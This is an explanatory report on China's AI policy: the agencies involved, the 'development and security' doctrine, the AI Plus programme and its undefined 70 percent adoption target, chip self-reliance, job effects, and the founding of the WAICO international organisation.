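# China's Development-First AI Policy and Its Warnings of Catastrophic Risk

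## Who makes China's AI policy, and what do "development" and "security" mean in it?

China and the United States lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese government treats AI mainly as a source of economic growth, technological self-reliance and influence abroad. It also has fairly detailed rules for AI services, and since 2025 its leaders have warned more sharply than before that AI brings unprecedented risks and could escape human control. The policy is "development-first" in that it ranks growth, self-reliance and wide use of AI above limits on building it.

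How seriously to take the warnings depends a good deal on how one reads Chinese official language. Officials use fixed phrases, several of which have more than one meaning, and a phrase matters far more in some documents than in others.

### The bodies that make policy

China's ministries answer to the Chinese Communist Party ("the Party"), either by reporting to Party commissions or through the Party committees inside each ministry. Matt Sheehan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* after the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president and the Party's general secretary. It maps the offices that matter for AI, but Sheehan warns that outsiders see the turf battles poorly and that parts of his map are informed speculation.

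| Body | What it is | Its part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo | The Party's top two dozen or so leaders, under Xi | Gives political direction; individual members oversee ministries and commissions |
| State Council | The cabinet, under Premier Li Qiang | Issued the two major AI plans, in 2017 and 2025 |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | The economic planning ministry | Coordinates AI policy across ministries; leads the AI Plus programme to spread AI through the economy |
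| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | The internet and data regulator | Writes and enforces most binding rules on AI |
| TC260 | A standards committee under the CAC | Drafts technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | The industry ministry | Co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them |
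| Ministry of Science and Technology | The science planner and funder | Advises leaders on where the science is going; led the 2017 plan |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | The diplomatic service | Runs AI diplomacy through its arms-control department |
| Ministry of State Security | The foreign intelligence service | Takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities |

Companies deal mostly with the CAC. It doubles as the office of a Party commission that Xi once chaired and that Cai Qi, his chief of staff, chairs now, which gives it close access to the top leadership. For most of the past five years it focused on politically unwelcome output, which it calls "content security". Over roughly the last two years it and its subordinate bodies have also taken up dangers such as psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). TC260 has set up a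 working group on AI safety and security, and Sheehan expects it to become a main channel for the state to deal with risks from the most advanced models.

The NDRC's role is harder to see. It had little to do with AI policy until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, when the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate the other ministries. Beijing never announced this, and Sheehan could not confirm how the coordination works. The better evidence of its role is that it signed the generative AI rules of July 2023 second, behind the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Signing order is one measure of an agency's rank, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025).

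Foreigners mostly hear from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, spoke for the ministry at a gathering with the United Nations' deputy secretary-general in Xi'an (Sun 2026, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*). The ministry does not write the domestic rules, which Sheehan sees as part of a general problem. He says the officials best placed to talk to Americans often lack power at home, and that powerful officials often have little experience of foreigners or little wish to meet them. The Ministry of State Security reaches the public through its minister's articles and through CICIR, a think tank that the American research centre CSIS describes as affiliated with the ministry in a translated text, *Global Security Initiative*.

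### How much a document weighs

How much a Chinese policy text counts depends on who issued it and whether it is binding, and a text from a senior body is not always binding.

Decisions of Party plenums, the full meetings of the Central Committee, have the highest standing. Similar wording carries more weight when it comes from a higher authority. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, treats the norms as soft law from a single ministry that did not necessarily reflect the leadership's views. In October 2023 Xi put nearly the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, which made them a principle of the leadership. In July 2024 a plenum called for a system to supervise AI safety. This was one clause in a long document, but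 ministries had to take account of it.

A leader's speech sets direction but creates no legal duties. Officials may later turn it into plans and rules, though this can take years. Xi's fullest remarks on AI used to come in Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders see only summaries. His keynote at the July 2026 World AI Conference was long, public, and addressed to a foreign as well as a domestic audience, so specialists paid it close attention in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, a collection of commentaries from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy.

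An opinion of the State Council tells ministries and local governments what to work towards, and it usually names an agency to lead. AI Plus, for example, first circulated as a phrase without a plan or a division of labour, and Singer and Sheehan called it "a policy meme". Provinces responded anyway; Liaoning, in the north-east, promised an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. In August 2025 the State Council issued an opinion directing ministries and local governments to work towards AI Plus. Ministries also issue lower-level opinions, often jointly. Eight bodies, including the CAC and the NDRC, signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

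None of this binds companies the way the CAC's "measures" do. China has no single AI law. It has general laws on data and cybersecurity and, beneath them, measures for particular technologies, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains. Scholars have drafted comprehensive AI laws, which foreign writers sometimes quote, but the drafts have no legal effect.

A technical framework such as TC260's ranks low on both counts because it is voluntary and written by a standards committee, but it can matter more to engineers than a speech does. Its list of risks becomes the plan for later standards, which companies use to work out how to satisfy the CAC. After the generative AI rules of 2023, TC260's document on basic security requirements made it clearer to developers how to comply.

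An article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, carries the weight of its author's office. When the minister of state security writes there about AI, the article can be read as his ministry's approved view, though it is not an order. State newspapers vary more. An opinion piece in *People's Daily* that explains a plenum decision is close to official commentary, but an interview in the English-language press is much weaker evidence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), for example, excerpts an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with an editors' note that the views are not necessarily the paper's. It shows that an editor may print such an argument in China, but it is little evidence of what the government intends.

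### Anquan, "controllable" and loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning protection from accident, and security, meaning protection from attack or subversion. In the bilingual edition of its national security white paper, the State Council Information Office (2025) translates the word as "safety" when discussing the workplace and "security" when discussing the nation, but uses both for AI, writing "AI safety and security".

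In AI policy, the safety sense is clearest in the 2024 plenum decision. The decision puts its AI clause in a passage on emergencies, near food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, and deals with generative AI content elsewhere. Sheehan concluded that the drafters had large-scale threats to the public in mind. The security sense is clearest in the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what a user sees next. The rules require an *anquan* evaluation to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and material that infringes citizens' rights.

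"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is more ambiguous still, with three senses in ordinary official use. It can mean that people stay in control of AI, as in the Chinese text of the Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议), which lists it with reliability and fairness as a quality that AI technology should have. It can mean freedom from foreign technology, as in the white paper's call for a supply system that is 自主可控, literally "autonomous and controllable" but translated in the official English version as "self-reliant". And it can mean political control. For years leaders repeated that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judged from the context that they meant national security and state control over the technology, with little thought for technical safety. The CAC applies the political sense when its teams audit how chatbots answer sensitive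 questions.

The newer term *shikong* (失控), or loss of control, is less ambiguous. It refers to AI systems acting beyond people's ability to direct or stop them. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, wrote in the DigiChina collection that Xi's July 2026 speech was his first known use of the word for AI specifically, but she doubts that he means what foreign safety researchers mean by it. An essay in the Party's theoretical journal the day before the speech used "human control" to include preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI, which is much broader than the concern that AI systems will disobey people.

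Catastrophic-risk framing presents advanced AI chiefly as a possible cause of mass harm or human extinction. A text can discuss loss of control, which is one kind of danger, without adopting that framing. TC260's framework includes loss of control in a long classification of risks, many of them quite ordinary, so its inclusion does not show that officials see AI mainly as a threat to humanity.

### Development and security together

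The doctrine governing both terms is 统筹发展和安全, translated as "coordinating" or "integrating" development and security. Xi made it part of his national security thinking in 2014. It entered economic planning later. In *理论视野下的安全与发展*, an article on the theory of the relationship, Jie Dalei (节大磊) highlights the October 2020 plenum, which made the doctrine part of the guiding thought for the 2021–2025 five-year plan. The current plan, for 2026 to 2030, keeps it as a principle.

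The doctrine started as a correction to the pursuit of growth at any cost. For decades the Party judged local officials largely by their growth figures. In early 2022 it sent committees across the country a study manual that describes development and security as the two wings of a bird or two wheels of a cart. *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, the Center for Strategic Translation's introduction to the manual, connects the doctrine with self-reliance. According to the manual, China's greatest weakness was "strangleholds", the points in a supply chain where a foreign government can cut off a technology. The Center's editors cannot tell whether the manual's security arguments are the real reasons for a policy or a way to win a reluctant bureaucracy's support for existing policies, and the same caution applies to AI.

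"Security" in the doctrine also includes the Party's position. The white paper puts political security first among all kinds of security and defines its core as the safety of the regime and the socialist system.

People who discuss Chinese AI policy often quote a stronger formula, that failing to develop is itself the greatest threat to security. The formula appears as 不发展是最大的不安全 in the fourth chapter of the State Council Information Office's *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025), the Chinese original of the white paper, published on 12 May 2025. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) translated it as "the failure to develop is the greatest insecurity". The phrase is older than the white paper. Sheehan had called it a long-standing Party expression in August 2024, and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan had used it as the title of an analysis of China's generative AI rules. It is unclear who said it first.

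People who quote the passage tend to leave out that the sentence concerns the whole economy and does not mention AI, although a later paragraph calls many new technologies double-edged swords and promises legislation on AI. They also tend to leave out the chapter's next proposition, that without high-level security there is no high-quality development. The two propositions together do not rank development and security, and neither does the doctrine, in which development is the "primary task" and national security the "number one priority". In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development*, a *Qiushi* article, state security minister Chen Yixin (2026) repeats both labels and describes technological competition between the great powers as "close-quarters combat".

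An official can therefore cite the doctrine to support almost any balance between development and security. Zhang Ming, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, drew on the same idea to argue that China must not sacrifice growth to security, in a speech that appears in Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*. Because the slogans are so flexible, the evidence that development comes first in AI has to come from what Beijing funds and permits.

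### Swings between control and growth since 2017

Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders put development first when they feel technologically behind, loosening the rules and using AI to drive growth, and reassert control when they feel strong. Control is also easier to impose when the economy is healthy than when it is weak. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

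From 2017 to early 2020, China was trying to catch up. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, the science ministry was in charge, and regulation was minimal. Chinese start-ups' share of global equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. From 2020 to late 2022, with Chinese firms dominant in facial recognition and the economy growing by 8.4 percent in 2021, Beijing cracked down on its technology companies. It stopped the payments firm Ant Group's share listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and let the CAC write the first rules on algorithms and deepfakes.

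The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence. The United States had imposed controls on advanced chips a month earlier, and China's economy grew only 3.1 percent that year. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft rule requiring generated text and training data to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars published objections, companies lobbied, and the July version was much less strict. A planned general AI law was delayed.

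The fourth period began in early 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched the best American models of the time. Confidence returned, but the economy stayed weak, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter. Singer and Sheehan regard this as the first time their two drivers have pulled in opposite directions, and they declined to predict the result.

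The first period fits the account somewhat poorly, since growth then was steady at about 6.5 percent and the rules were still light. How far behind China felt seems to explain more than the economy does. The account may also separate control and growth too sharply. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, observed in an earlier DigiChina *Forum* on the current five-year plan that regulation features prominently in the plan's chapter on emerging industries. Beijing evidently regards some rules as a way to develop a sector.

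Events in 2026 mostly fit the prediction that China tightens control over AI when it is in a stronger position. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* lists official documents including measures on human-like chatbots in April, opinions on AI agents in May, a third version of TC260's framework in September and, in October, a proposed revision of the export-control catalogue with interim registration for exports of the affected technologies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's July speech to lead to more testing of models before release. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk firm, directly linked the leadership's new attention to safety to Chinese models nearing the frontier. She wrote that officials had thought the problem distant while Chinese models lagged.

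But the government is still promoting AI. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes the agent opinions as following a familiar "dual-track playbook" of faster development and stronger security at once, and a plan to spread AI through the software industry came out less than two weeks before the new framework. These texts are much milder than the fines and cancelled listings of the crackdown. The year's policy seems to tilt towards control within the fourth period, and controls now cover the behaviour of agents and the export of technology as well as political content.

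## What does putting development first commit China to?

Officials can cite the doctrine of development and security for almost any policy, so the programme they have to carry out is a better guide to their priorities. For AI, that programme is AI Plus. The State Council (2025) published a formal plan for it on 26 August, *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (document no. 11 of 2025). The name copies "Internet Plus", a 2015 policy. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, explains that Internet Plus mostly linked customers to existing services, such as taxis and restaurants. With AI Plus, the State Council also wants to change how people produce goods and services.

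### Six areas and eight supports

The State Council lists six areas in which it wants AI in wide use.

| Area | What the State Council asks for |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models and AI research tools; joint work with quantum technology, biomanufacturing and 6G |
| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and services; intelligent farm machinery; companies built around AI from the start |
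| Consumption | Connected cars, AI phones, home robots and wearables; digital assistants and companionship apps |
| People's livelihoods | New ways of working; AI in teaching, medical diagnosis and elder care |
| Governance | AI in city management, government paperwork, public tenders, public security and environmental monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Shared technology and help for poorer countries; governance through the United Nations |

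The eight supports are models, data, computing power, help for application developers, open-source software, talent, policy and law, and security. Several use state resources. Ministries are to increase public funding, build up "patient capital" (money from investors who can wait years for a return) and use government purchasing to create demand. Publicly funded projects are to release copyrighted material for others to use as data. The State Council also wants officials to be more tolerant of failed trials, which matters because a failed project can damage an official's career.

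The State Council's opinions do not limit how capable a model may be. Only the last of their 25 measures is wholly about dangers from AI itself. It covers opaque models, hallucinations (confident but false output) and algorithmic bias, and it calls for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The measure before it includes two sentences on AI law, ethics and security reviews. Elsewhere, "risk" sometimes means a bad investment by a state fund, and a measure on "safety and security governance" is mostly about using AI for policing, disaster response and control of online information.

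The wording also favors development. The English translation uses "accelerate" more than twenty times, once for AI governance and otherwise almost always for research, products or adoption. The language is more cautious for medicine and government offices, where AI is to spread "in an orderly fashion".

This is fairly weak evidence of how much Beijing worries about AI, because a document written to spread a technology will focus on its uses, and the binding rules are in the CAC's measures. It is better evidence of what local officials will try to deliver, since they have dates and percentages for adoption but only general instructions for safety.

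### What the 70 percent target measures

The opinions set a target of more than 70 percent by 2027 for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents, and more than 90 percent by 2030. They set no numerical target for 2035, by which time China should have fully entered an "intelligent" economy and society.

The State Council did not define the rate. The Chinese phrase is 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, the adoption rate of "new-generation smart terminals, agents and other applications", and the sentence has no denominator. Readers have interpreted it differently. Geopolitechs took the target to mean over 70 percent of people in China, while Vedomosti, a Russian business newspaper, took the 2030 figure to mean 90 percent of the sectors of the economy. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (China Electronics News, 2025) listed connected cars, AI phones and smart-home equipment as examples of the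 devices and called the 70 percent an optimistic estimate. The NDRC briefed reporters three days after the opinions came out, but Xinhua's account of the briefing, *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025), gives the percentages without explaining them.

Chinese planners do define such rates when they want to. In the annex to a national 5G plan, they set a target of 85 percent for personal use, defined as the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population. They also set a target of 45 percent for industry, defined as the share of large and medium-sized industrial firms that use 5G in production or operations.

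The choice of denominator makes a large difference, as the official count of generative-AI users illustrates. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (Wang, 2026) reports an estimate by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which tracks internet use, that China had more than 700 million such users by the middle of 2026, a penetration rate of over 50 percent. CNNIC's previous figures indicate that this rate is a share of the whole population. At the end of 2025 it counted 602 million users and a rate of 42.8 percent (Xinhua, *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges*, 2026), and dividing 602 million by 0.428 gives about 1.41 billion, the population of China.

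On that base, 70 percent is about 985 million people, some 285 million more than in mid-2026. The number of users was 515 million in June 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). It therefore grew by 87 million in the second half of that year and by nearly 100 million in the next six months. At the latest pace, it would reach just under a billion by the end of 2027, and China would narrowly meet the target.

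If the base is instead the 1.125 billion people who were online at the end of 2025, the rate in mid-2026 was already about 62 percent. China would then need only another 88 million users to reach 70 percent, and could pass it around the end of 2026. The choice of base makes an even bigger difference to the 2030 target of 90 percent, which is about 1.01 billion AI users if the base is internet users and about 1.27 billion if it is the whole population. To reach the higher number, China would first have to bring some 140 million more people online.

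Neither calculation measures exactly what the target covers. In CNNIC's survey, 76 percent of users had used AI to answer questions, which requires neither an agent nor a new device. Other available measures give an even wider range. Data on device purchases come from Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026), and figures for monthly users of AI apps come from the data firm QuestMobile, as TechNode (2026) reported. QuestMobile's count excludes AI features that phone makers build into their devices. The two industry figures come from ministries.

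| What is counted | Latest rate |
|---|---|
| Generative-AI users, as a share of the population | about 50% |
| Generative-AI users, as a share of internet users | about 62% |
| Monthly users of AI-native apps, as a share of the population | about 35% |
| Internet users who bought a smart device online in the past six months | 38.7% |
| Manufacturers above a size threshold that use AI | over 30% |
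| AI "penetration" in key industries, undefined | over 80% |

Counting agents themselves makes the target look much more distant. IT之家's *我国活跃智能体已近 500 万个，到 2030 年中国 AI 算力市场规模或暴增 300%* (2026) cites an industry assessment of AI computing power that put the number of active agents in China at 4.95 million in 2026, about one for every 280 people. The assessment forecast 197 million by 2030, which would still be only one for every seven people. One agent can serve many people, though, so these ratios don't measure the rate of use either.

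Local governments have adopted the target anyway. *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the AI plan of the Chongqing city government (重庆市人民政府), repeats the 90 percent target for 2030 in the same words and adds a local goal of 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the intelligent economy. Jilin province followed in November 2026, as 第一财经's *吉林：到2030年新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超90％* (2026) reported. An undefined percentage probably suits these governments, since each can choose a measure it can meet. But if officials announce in 2027 that China has passed 70 percent, the figure will mean little unless they also publish their method.

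### What had changed by late 2026

AI adoption had clearly grown, but the official figures are hard to compare. The NDRC put AI penetration in "key industries" above 80 percent, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), published on 1 December. The industry ministry's figure is that over 30 percent of manufacturing firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan used AI. Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026) reported it in August, citing unnamed statistics, and a director-general at the ministry gave it later in the year, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Both figures could be right, for instance if the NDRC counts an industry as reached once some of its firms use AI. The 30 percent figure is more useful because its denominator is known.

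Leading smart factories were well ahead of the rest, using AI in more than 70 percent of their work settings, according to the same August statistics. By November the NDRC had counted more than 56,000 smart factories of all kinds, and by December more than 30 national "pilot bases", where companies can try AI applications before paying for full installation.

Investment recovered strongly from its slump in early 2025. According to the CNNIC report that Global Times covered, AI companies in China closed 1,255 financing deals worth about 250 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. That was 78 percent of the number of deals in all of 2025 but 182 percent of the money, so the average deal more than doubled in size. Economic Information Daily, a Xinhua newspaper, reported in October 2026 that the core AI industry had reached 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, up 40 percent in a year by a state research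 academy's estimate. Humanoid robots had also moved into production. AgiBot shipped over 8,600 in the first half of 2026, and its rival UBTech opened a plant in September with a planned output of more than 10,000 a year.

Growth in the AI industry doesn't necessarily make the wider economy more productive. At a press conference in October, Wang Guanhua of the National Bureau of Statistics attributed part of AI's contribution to growth to the demand it creates for chips, servers and smart devices, according to Liu's *AI applications expand, fueling China's economic growth* (2026). Making that equipment adds to output immediately, but neither AI adoption rates nor the size of the industry shows whether factories that use AI then produce more per worker.

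### From programme to plans: manufacturing and the five-year plan

The manufacturing plan is the most detailed example of ministries turning AI Plus into tasks for others. MIIT and its co-signers dated it 25 December 2025, four months after the opinions. By 2027 they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, and China to have 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 widely used applications. They also want two or three companies with enough influence to build a global ecosystem around their products.

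Much of the pressure to adopt AI comes from the state as owner, customer and funder. Large state-owned enterprises are to go first and offer their plants for testing AI at scale. Local governments can hand out "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which cut the cost for smaller firms, and a national AI investment fund is to back promising projects. An appendix makes proposals for individual industries, including models that adjust steel production in real time, automated cutting and welding for shipbuilding, and AI screening of candidate drugs for pharmaceuticals.

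These targets are easier to check than the 70 percent target because agents and datasets can be counted, but they still measure supply. A ministry could reach 1,000 industrial agents without learning whether factories find them useful. The planners seem aware of a related danger, since they warn companies against "rat race" competition, in which too many firms chase the same business.

Two of the plan's 21 measures deal with security. They cover detecting deepfakes, protecting training data, reducing hallucinations and setting up a system for firms to report and share information on AI risks. These mostly address problems a factory manager would have with an unreliable system. The reporting system could matter more widely, because regulators need a channel like this to learn of accidents early.

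The current (15th) five-year plan puts AI Plus into national economic planning. In one sentence, the Party's recommendations for the plan call for faster innovation in AI, breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, and a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data. *实体经济和数字经济深度融合发展报告（2025）* (Cao, Ling and colleagues, 2025) quotes that sentence. It reappeared word for word in October 2026, in official opinions on "new quality productive forces", the Party's term for growth that comes from advanced technology. By then officials were to "fully implement" AI Plus. The opinions' AI passage ends with one sentence on monitoring, early warning and keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable.

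The draft outline of the plan, which the government gave the national legislature in March 2026, went into more technical detail. Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) lists AI that handles several kinds of data at once, agents, AI in robots, swarm intelligence (many systems acting together), and artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work). AGI appears as a direction for research, while the near-term commitment is to applications. The government is to "explore development paths" for AGI, but in the work report of the same day it promised faster adoption of devices and agents and large-scale commercial use.

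The government did pair the two halves of the doctrine again that summer. The Politburo met on 30 July to plan economic work for the rest of the year and, Economic Daily reported, called first for AI Plus and new forms of the "intelligent economy", then for a better system of AI governance.

### Self-reliance

All of this depends on chips and software, and the United States can restrict both. Xi addressed the problem on 25 April 2025, four months before the opinions, at the Politburo's second study session on AI. The first was in October 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told his colleagues to "face disparities head-on" and to concentrate on mastering core technologies, naming high-end chips and foundational software. Foundational software means programs that other software runs on, such as operating systems.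 For AI, the gap includes the tools that let developers use a chip efficiently, so a country can design a fast chip that few people want to build on.

Xi called for a system of AI hardware and software that is 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), meaning free from dependence on foreign technology. Later in the same readout, after a sentence on risks, he used "controllable" to mean keeping AI itself under control.

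To close the gap, Xi proposed using intellectual property rules, taxes and public spending, government procurement, access to state facilities, and finance for science and technology. He also called for AI education at every level of schooling. He placed these tools within what the Party calls the new whole-nation system (新型举国体制), in which the state concentrates money and talent on a few technologies it considers decisive. But he also described an innovation system "led by enterprises", in which companies work with universities and research institutes.

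The later plans repeat the emphasis. In its opinions, the State Council supports breakthroughs in AI chips, the software around them and very large computing clusters. The manufacturing plan covers the hardware in more detail: chips for training models, chips for running them on devices, servers, and the fast connections between chips. In August 2026, Xinhua reported the research plans for 2026–30 of Xin Guobin, a vice-minister at MIIT. High-performance training chips still headed the list, which suggests that the ministry thought the gap was still open.

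China had made progress by then. Wang's report for Xinhua gives China's total computing power for AI as 2,185 EFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second) in June 2026, up 177 percent in a year. The total does not separate Chinese chips from foreign ones, so it is a poor measure of self-reliance. The first cluster of 100,000 AI chips built entirely with domestic core technology, including chips, storage and networking, is better evidence. The same report describes it as in use. The number of chips shows that Chinese suppliers can build at scale, but not how each chip compares with the best American ones.

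### Why growth matters so much, and what happens to jobs

The planners' reasons for AI Plus are mainly economic. The NDRC expected it to raise demand, speed the shift to new sources of growth and attract foreign investment, according to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site. When the NDRC presented the programme in August 2025, households were spending little, companies were competing fiercely and returns on investment were falling, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. These conditions gave the government a strong motive to look for something that would raise both investment and output per worker. The NDRC also admitted obstacles, including disagreement about what AI is good for and a poor match between what suppliers offer and what industry wants.

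Rivalry makes AI development more urgent. Xi spoke in April 2025 of seizing the moment to "win superiority" in AI, and Huo Fupeng, who directs an NDRC centre for innovation, called the next one to two years a "critical window" for putting AI to use. If officials believe that, they can name what China would lose by delaying for safety, while the benefit of a delay is uncertain.

The planners hardly use ageing as a third reason for AI Plus in the opinions, even though China's working-age population is shrinking and fewer workers will have to support more pensioners. They come closest when they propose agents for jobs that employers struggle to fill and mention AI in elder care. Ageing may well be part of their thinking, but the text doesn't support presenting it as the official case for AI Plus.

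Where workers are plentiful, the same technology threatens jobs. In November 2025, DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that AI could eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years and shake society to its foundations, Vedomosti reported. He wanted AI companies to warn the public which occupations would go first. It was unusual for someone from a Chinese company to say this at an official event, and his forecast is far more drastic than anything in the opinions.

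In August 2025 the State Council treated AI mainly as a source of new or better jobs. It asked for AI training to help people start businesses or find new work, for assessments of the risk to employment, and for innovation money to go to fields that create many jobs. By November 2026 the NDRC was saying more about people who lose out. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its high-technology department, promised closer monitoring and early warning of AI replacing workers, and a social-insurance system that keeps up with changes in employment, with a safety net for everyone. IT之家 reported the remarks in *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警，做好兜底性、普惠性社会保障*. Wang also promised action on emotional dependence on chatbots and on crimes committed with AI, with particular protection for old people and children.

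The NDRC's other answer is to steer AI first towards work that people are glad to give up. It gives priority to mining, work at height and disaster relief, and describes the work it has in mind as "dangerous, dirty, tiring, tedious and difficult". But at the same press conference Wang praised agents in finance, logistics and foreign trade that review contracts, file customs and tax declarations and settle insurance claims. This is ordinary office work, and only "tedious" describes it.

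## What does China offer developing countries on AI, and why?

Global cooperation is the last of the six areas in the State Council's AI Plus plan, but China's AI diplomacy predates it. Since October 2023, Beijing has offered developing countries a larger say in the rules for AI, along with training and shared technology. In July 2026 it added membership of a new international organisation based in Shanghai. Officials justify the offer much as they justify AI Plus at home, by treating falling behind as a danger in itself.

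### From the 2023 Initiative to the 2025 Action Plan

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum in Beijing on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad. The Initiative is a short list of principles and came with no funding. In it, Xi called for human control of AI and a greater voice for developing countries, and objected to blocs that keep others from developing the technology.

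China then took the issue to the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted its resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building in 2024. Capacity-building is the UN's term for giving a country the people, equipment and institutions to use a technology for itself. In *Full text*, the official English version of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) stressed that the Assembly had adopted the resolution by consensus. No government, including the American one, insisted on a vote. Consensus is fairly easy to get for a non-binding resolution, but it let China cite the text as the agreed view of the whole UN.

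A Chinese capacity-building plan and a "friendship group" of countries at the UN followed. GMT8 Press (2025) reported that by September 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states, had welcomed all of these in a joint statement.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the organisers of the 2025 World AI Conference released on 26 July, turned the principles into tasks. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives all thirteen points. The fourth covers power supply, networks, data centres and computing power, and includes support for the "Global South" (a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) to build AI services suited to local conditions. Under the twelfth, leading AI countries would help others through joint laboratories, training,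 shared datasets and events that match suppliers with buyers. These events are trade promotion as much as aid, since China has many suppliers.

The document's opening paragraph mentions "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities, and its tenth point is devoted to safety. That point proposes testing systems for risk, sharing information on threats and building ways to respond to emergencies. Under one item in the twelfth point, countries would also set up platforms for recognising each other's security assessments, so a government without its own testers could rely on another's. The eleventh point backs two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governance. The document addresses "all parties" throughout. It sets no sums or deadlines of its own and makes nobody responsible for any of the thirteen points.

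### WAICO

On the day the Action Plan came out, the Chinese government proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). CGTN (2026) described the proposal as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. In June 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was speeding up preparations and that anyone could join (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, a year after the proposal, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present.

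Eight more signed at the end of that month. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names them. *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from the car and technology site Supercar Blondie, lists all of the original 29.

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
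| Asia and the Middle East | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

That makes 37. Chinese officials were counting 38 founding members by early November.

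The 37 countries on WAICO's list include major developing countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, not only Beijing's closest partners. But no member of the G7 or the European Union signed in July. India, the most populous developing country, is also missing, and it has joined Pax Silica, an American-led framework for securing AI supply chains. Thailand is not on the list either, although its prime minister praised WAICO on stage in Shanghai.

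China has kept inviting richer countries to join Waico. In October it invited the European Commission, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026), citing a Brussels news outlet. The EU had already joined Pax Silica. In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States in an article for People's Daily, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, citing the South China Morning Post.

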